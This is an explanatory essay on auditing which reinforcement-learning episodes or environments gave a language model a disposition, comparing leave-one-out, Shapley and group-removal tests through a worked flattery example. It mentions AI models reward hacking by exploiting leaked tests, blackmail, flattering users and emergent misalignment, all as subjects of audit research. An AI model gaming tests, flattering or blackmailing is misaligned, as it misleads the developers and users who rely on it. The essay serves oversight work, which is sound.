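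Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The production versions had gone through further stages, including reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests that included harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. Taken at face value, these results imply that the reinforcement learning episodes, even taken together, were not a but-for cause of most of these behaviors.

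The researchers warn against applying this to other companies' models. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, and the tests may miss what it changes. Reinforcement learning could also matter without showing up in this comparison. If an earlier model acquired a habit through rewards and then wrote the fine-tuning answers, the new model can learn the habit by imitation, as OpenAI suspects happened with the goblins. Removing the new model's reinforcement learning episodes would then leave the habit in place.

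### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a leave-one-out measurement for a disposition that many episodes rewarded in a language model. Liu and colleagues removed single records and retrained, but in a small grid world. Nautiyal's closest experiment used a language model with a planted habit, but deleted all the rollouts that had earned a bonus. Shu and colleagues also describe a critical gap in data attribution for reinforcement learning after pretraining. An unpublished or obscure measurement may exist, but the claim that single episodes have almost no influence on such dispositions rests on theory, toy examples and analogies with other kinds of training.

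The number of training runs required probably explains much of this. The final rates of the habit in Nautiyal's three runs had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With that much variation, measuring a one-point effect with a standard error of half a point would take about 7,200 training runs with the episode and as many without it. If deleting a group changes the rate by 25 points, about 12 runs of each kind give the same relative precision.

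A more realistic experiment would vary how redundant the data are. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark for language models fine-tuned on facts. The benchmark changes one property of the data at a time, including redundancy, and keeps the training procedure fixed. For reinforcement learning, researchers could plant a habit, reward it in 100 episodes in some runs and 10,000 in others, and delete the same share of those episodes each time.

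## When a zero misleads an auditor, and what to measure instead

Until someone runs such an experiment, auditors must interpret near-zero scores without knowing how redundant the training data were. An accurate score of zero can still mislead an auditor who uses it to answer a question that leave-one-out doesn't address.

### Where the four views part

Two auditors could know how the model would have turned out after training on every possible subset of its episodes and still disagree about what caused its flattery. One might count only but-for causes while the other counts every contributing episode, and no further training run would show which is right.

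Much of this disagreement comes from choices people make before they measure anything. The strict view and the group view use the same but-for test, with the rest of training left in place, but on units of different sizes. The other two views can keep the single episode as the unit, but they give a different verdict because they are based on what the episode would have added to smaller sets of episodes, where there is less redundancy.

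Rege finds a similar confusion in research on learners that collect their own data, where people use the same words for different quantities. He sorts the methods by the unit they alter, what they assume about later data, and the outcome they measure. One method might alter a single record, keep the later data fixed and evaluate the next saved model. Another might alter a whole episode, collect new data and evaluate the finished model, so there is no reason to expect the two methods' scores to agree.

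Some methods also build in assumptions about redundancy. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) estimates the joint effects of many random subsets and then works out which examples would explain them. It assumes that effects add up and that only a small fraction of the examples matters for any one prediction. With 11.4 million examples, its formula gives roughly 617 subsets if about 50 examples matter, and about 39,000 if 5,000 do. The method is also biased toward short lists, so for a heavily redundant disposition it might return a few dozen episodes out of thousands that contributed equally. That would mislead an auditor at least as much as a list of zeros.

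### Would deleting this repair the model?

Leave-one-out influence is the right measure for a single episode, and the effect of removing the whole group is the right measure for a group. The auditor should collect new episodes during retraining, because a company that retrains its model will have it generate new ones.

A zero here means deleting the item alone won't help. Deleting more items might still help, and changing this one might too, as when Google DeepMind replaced answers and Xiao and Aranguri switched labels.

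The best unit to delete may also be smaller than an episode. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studies traits that a model picks up from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words) worked much better than filtering whole training samples. The same could be true of a long rollout in which only a few phrases teach the habit, though that is an inference.

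### Where did the disposition come from?

When every episode scores zero, an auditor still can't tell whether the episodes together caused the disposition. Google DeepMind researchers point out that removing small amounts of data is a poor way to study a behavior that any large enough subset would cause. Ranking the episodes doesn't help either because, as Bai and Zhi observe, choosing the top examples is arbitrary when they all score zero.

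Exact zeros are the extreme case of leave-one-out scores understating joint value. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) considers duplicate rollouts whose joint value grows only logarithmically with their number. If the value of m copies is log(1 + m), the leave-one-out scores of eight copies add up to 43% of their joint value, and the scores of 100 copies add up to 22%.

To find the source, the auditor needs to know both what a group of episodes could teach by itself and what the model would lose without it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) defines both quantities in terms of a model's certainty about a prediction. Information gain is the certainty that comes from training on a set of examples alone, and information loss is the certainty that disappears when that set is removed from the full data. The paper proves that the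 two are nearly equal when the data are very noisy.

A small calculation with their formulas shows how far redundancy can separate them. Suppose there are 100 identical examples, and the noise in each is as large as the model's initial uncertainty. Removing one example loses 0.005 nats of information, while training on it alone gains 0.35 nats, about 70 times as much. If the noise variance is 10,000 times as large, both figures are about 0.00005, but then all 100 examples together provide only 0.005. So the two tests agree while the data leave the matter mostly open, and they separate once the data have settled it. A saturated disposition is like the settled case. (These scores measure certainty only, so they don't distinguish episodes that encourage a behavior from ones that discourage it.)

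### Which source should be changed first?

Shapley values rank the sources, but they don't show how many of them the company has to change. Suppose a model is trained on essay feedback and customer service, and learns to flatter its users. If either source is enough to cause the flattery, each gets half of the credit, and the company has to change both. If the flattery requires both sources, each still gets half, but changing either one is enough.

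The shares can't distinguish these situations because Shapley values reduce the results from 1,023 possible nonempty training sets, built from ten sources, to ten numbers. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this point in general in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* and give an example where the Shapley values are the same but the best choice of data differs. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly shows that two AI models with identical responses each get positive credit, even though either could replace the other.

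*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that picking the data with the highest Shapley values can do no better than picking at random. Selecting by Shapley value worked much better on datasets with added noise than on clean ones. This suggests that Shapley values are more useful for spotting bad items among good ones than for choosing among many items that do the same thing.

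Tian and colleagues attribute part of the problem to averaging over test cases that call for different strengths. They show that, under certain assumptions, the values are much more informative for a single test case. An auditor could likewise score praise and agreement separately, so that averaging doesn't hide a source responsible for only one kind of flattery.

To decide what to change first, the auditor should measure the effect of changing each source alone and together with others, then look for the easiest change that ends the disposition. Developers often make such changes to whole environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, along with changes to the surrounding software, during one reinforcement learning run.

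### Would it return in the next run?

The graders, prompts and environments carry over to the next run, but the next model will generate its own episodes, so nobody can delete a past episode from that run. An episode's influence on the last run, whether or not it is zero, is therefore very weak evidence about the next one.

For this question, the auditor needs the rate of the behavior across several new runs, with and without the suspected source. Rege's main target holds fixed everything up to and including the episode, which suits an investigation of one finished model. To forecast the next run, the auditor would have to average over the histories that might occur. Shapley values that rely on retraining also describe what tends to happen under a training method, which is a drawback for explaining one model but an advantage here.

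The next training run may also use different data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have picked up its goblin references partly from its fine-tuning data, and a test that removed only the reward would have missed that source.

### Three environments

Suppose environments A, B and C supply 600, 300 and 100 episodes that reward flattery. Any 200 of these episodes are enough to make the model a flatterer, and fewer have no effect. Removing some episodes doesn't change how many of the others occur. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they let us work out every result.

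| Environments in training | Rewarding episodes | Does the model flatter? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1,000 | Yes |
| A and B | 900 | Yes |
| A and C | 700 | Yes |
| B and C | 400 | Yes |
| A | 600 | Yes |
| B | 300 | Yes |
| C | 100 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

Removing any one episode leaves 999, so every episode scores zero. Removing any one environment leaves at least 400, so every environment scores zero too. Removing both A and B leaves only C's 100 episodes, and the flattery ends.

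If we add the environments in a random order, whichever of A and B comes first turns the model into a flatterer. C never makes a difference, because it is too small to do so alone and unnecessary once A or B has been added. The Shapley values, calculated by environment, are therefore one half each for A and B and zero for C.

If we treat the episodes as the units, each one gets 1/1,000 of the credit, and C's episodes together get a tenth. C's episodes also pass the NESS test. All 100 of them plus any 100 of A's make a set that is just large enough, so every episode in the set is necessary.

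| Measure | By environment | By episode |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for A, B and C | 0 for every episode |
| NESS test | A and B are causes, C isn't | Every episode is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 for A and B, 0 for C | 1/801 for every episode |
| Shapley value | 1/2 for A and B, 0 for C | 0.6 for A's episodes, 0.3 for B's, 0.1 for C's |

### Why the unit changes the verdict on C

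C's 100 episodes can make a difference only when between 100 and 199 other rewarding episodes are present. If we keep or drop whole environments, the number of others is 0, 300, 600 or 900, so C never makes a difference. If we can remove episodes one at a time, C makes a difference in many sets, such as one with 150 episodes from A and none from B.

Both verdicts on C are correct. A company that can only switch environments on and off gains nothing by removing C, so C's zero is the right answer for repairing the current model. But it is a bad guide to the next one. Suppose the company deletes A and B, retrains, sees that the flattery is gone, and then doubles the size of C for the next model. C now supplies 200 rewarding episodes, and the flattery returns.

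The shares by environment also depend on how many episodes it takes to produce the disposition, which an auditor usually won't know.

| Episodes needed | Smallest removal that ends the flattery | Shapley values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 200 | A and B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 350 | A and B, or A and C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 450 | A | 1, 0, 0 |

The shares by episode stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every row. This makes them easier to calculate, but an auditor can't tell from them which removal would work.

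### A procedure for finding the source

The auditor starts by grouping the episodes by environment and by reward component. This takes no training runs, but it can easily separate episodes that teach the same behavior. In *Avalon-M1*, three coding environments leaked answers in different ways: one returned the names of hidden tests, another exposed the correct fix in the project's version history, and a third left reference solutions accessible to the model. A model might learn to look for leaked answers from any of the three, so removing one could leave the habit intact. The *Avalon-M1* developers grouped the problems by mechanism instead of by environment, and an auditor should probably try both.

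The content of the episodes can also mislead an auditor. Few people would look in role-play for the source of blackmail, as Google DeepMind did. The researchers chose most of their groups by guessing, and found one useful group only after testing each part of the dataset separately.

Next, the auditor deletes increasing shares of the suspected episodes and plots the rate of the behavior against the share deleted. In the example, the rate doesn't change until more than 80% are deleted, so an auditor who stopped at 75% would see a flat line. Google DeepMind made a similar plot by randomly mixing answers from Gemini with answers from OLMo 3's data. Confusion about dates changed smoothly with the mixture, while blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers and its results were noisier.

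Such plots are slow to make. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, made them for only one behavior and one ranking method, because a single line took more than two hours even in their small-scale setup. Deleting many episodes also reduces the total amount of training, which can change the model's behavior regardless of what those episodes rewarded. Replacing the deleted episodes with neutral ones avoids this problem, provided the replacements don't themselves affect the behavior being measured.

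Running the test at a smaller scale saves money but can change the answer. If the auditor keeps 30% of the episodes in the example, A supplies 180, B 90 and C 30. Removing A then leaves 120, too few to produce the flattery. The auditor would conclude that fixing A is enough, although doing so would change nothing in the full run.

### Testing groups together and alone

The next step is to remove pairs of groups. Three environments have three pairs, but 24 groups have 276. Removing pairs can also miss the redundancy. If 50 episodes were enough to teach flattery in the example, the model would still flatter after any two environments were removed.

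An auditor could predict the effects of larger removals from a sample of smaller ones. When Heidari and colleagues tried this, a predictor that allowed for pairs did better than fixed scores but worse than their best method. One that also allowed for triples did worse than fixed scores.

Removing all the suspected groups at once often takes less compute. If the disposition survives, its source is elsewhere. If it disappears, the auditor can add each group back on its own, which takes 25 conditions in total for 24 groups. This would find A and B in the example, but it would miss two groups of 150 episodes that produce the disposition only together.

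Adding back one group tests whether that group is sufficient when the rest of training stays in place. The auditor can also train on the group alone. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has a useful design for studying reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. The researchers trained each model three times on hackable tasks alone, and also mixed those tasks into other training. As a control, they trained two of the models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks whose tests the model couldn't edit to pass. However, they ran the control only once per model, and one reward-hacking run damaged the model so badly that only 11% of its answers on one test were usable.

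Training on a group of examples alone can overstate the group's effect in the full run. In *Concept Influence* (2026), training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked most misaligned could make a model much more "evil" than training on the full mixture. The rest of the data may have counteracted those examples.

The test can also fail when the group did contribute. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes an attempt to cause misalignment with web documents that an attribution method had picked out. The researchers turned the documents into prompt-answer pairs, kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs for each of three features, and fine-tuned models on them. None of these models became coherently misaligned. The method may have chosen the wrong documents, 1,000 pairs may have been too few, or the conversion may have removed whatever mattered. In the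 example, C also fails this test, although its episodes could help produce the disposition in a different mixture.

### Comparing with random removal

The auditor should compare each group removal with the removal of an equal number of random episodes. Suppose the run in the example also contained 9,000 unrelated episodes. Removing A and B deletes 900 episodes and ends the flattery. A random 900 of the 10,000 would include only about 90 that reward flattery, so the flattery would stay. The difference is good evidence that the content of A and B matters, not just their size.

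The comparison with random removal is less informative when almost every episode rewards the disposition. If the 9,000 unrelated episodes were absent, removing a random 900 of the remaining 1,000 would end the flattery just as well as removing A and B. An auditor who finds no difference between removing the suspected group and removing random episodes may therefore have picked the wrong group, or some of many interchangeable episodes. Training without any of the suspected episodes can help distinguish these two cases.

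For the three environments, the whole procedure takes 57 runs if the auditor repeats each condition three times:

| Condition | Runs |
|---|---|
| Full training | 3 |
| Four different shares of the rewarding episodes removed | 12 |
| One environment removed | 9 |
| Two environments removed, which also tests the remaining one | 9 |
| All three removed | 3 |
| Random removals of equal size for the seven group removals | 21 |

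Leave-one-out for the 1,000 rewarding episodes would take 1,001 runs even without repeats, and in this example it would produce only zeros. Three runs per condition may be too few. If results vary as much as they did in Nautiyal's three runs, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 24 percentage points, so the auditor could detect only very large effects.

### When the model already had the disposition

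Every step can mislead if the disposition existed before reinforcement learning began. Removing any group of episodes, or all of them, then leaves the behavior in place. If training only elicited the disposition, each group also appears sufficient when tested alone.

The auditor should therefore measure the behavior in the starting model before running any removals. A low rate isn't conclusive if the model can barely hold a conversation. Rosser and Lee found, for instance, that before mid-training OLMo 3 gave a usable assistant's answer only 0.6% of the time.

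A more informative control is to train the starting model on unrelated episodes, such as arithmetic exercises. If it then flatters as much as the finished model, the episodes that rewarded flattery weren't necessary. If flattery increases by less than it did in the finished model, both stages probably contributed, and the auditor should report how much of the finished model's increase the control didn't reproduce.

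This control can fail too. An arithmetic grader might reward a cheerful tone without anyone intending it, so the auditor has to check that the control's rewards are neutral toward the disposition.

### What to write instead of "no influential episodes found"

A reader could easily take "no influential episodes found" to mean that the episodes had no influence. The report should state what the auditor removed, how training continued, how many runs there were and how large an effect the test could have missed. For the three environments, with made-up results, it might read:

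> Removing A, B or C alone had no effect we could distinguish from chance, though our test could have missed a change of up to 25 percentage points. Removing A and B together lowered the rate of flattery from 70% to 5%. Removing 900 random episodes left it at 72%. Either A or B alone restored the flattery, but C alone did not. The model generated new episodes after every removal, and we ran each condition 12 times. We did not test whether a larger version of C would restore the flattery.

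If there was no money for retraining, the auditor should make a more modest claim: "We estimated a near-zero influence for every episode. We did not remove any groups, so we don't know whether the episodes produced the behavior together." The auditor should also name the estimation method.

### Which experiments would settle the disputes

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts, and the auditor can propose an experiment for each.

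| Dispute | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Were the episodes redundant or irrelevant? | Remove all of them, then add groups back | If the disposition disappears and then returns, they were redundant |
| Did training teach the disposition or bring it out? | Train the starting model on unrelated episodes | If the disposition appears anyway, it was probably already latent |
| Did the reward or the tasks cause it? | Keep the tasks and change only the suspected preference | If the disposition disappears, the reward was necessary |
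| Did the goblins come from the reward or the reused rollouts? | Train with both, with each alone and with neither | If either alone is enough, the habit was overdetermined |
| Did B contribute or was it only a backup? | Test the models saved just before and after B | If B changed nothing, it was a backup |
| Did an early episode matter mainly through later ones? | Remove it under both replay and recollection | A large gap means that its effect on later data mattered |

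Testing B requires no retraining if the company kept the saved models and B came in a separate block. The test of an early episode is the least practical, because the effect would usually be too small to detect.

Two auditors could agree on every entry in the table of the three environments and still disagree about whether C was a cause. They can advise the company without resolving that, as long as they specify whether the company will remove whole environments or single episodes, and whether the advice is about the current model or the next one.
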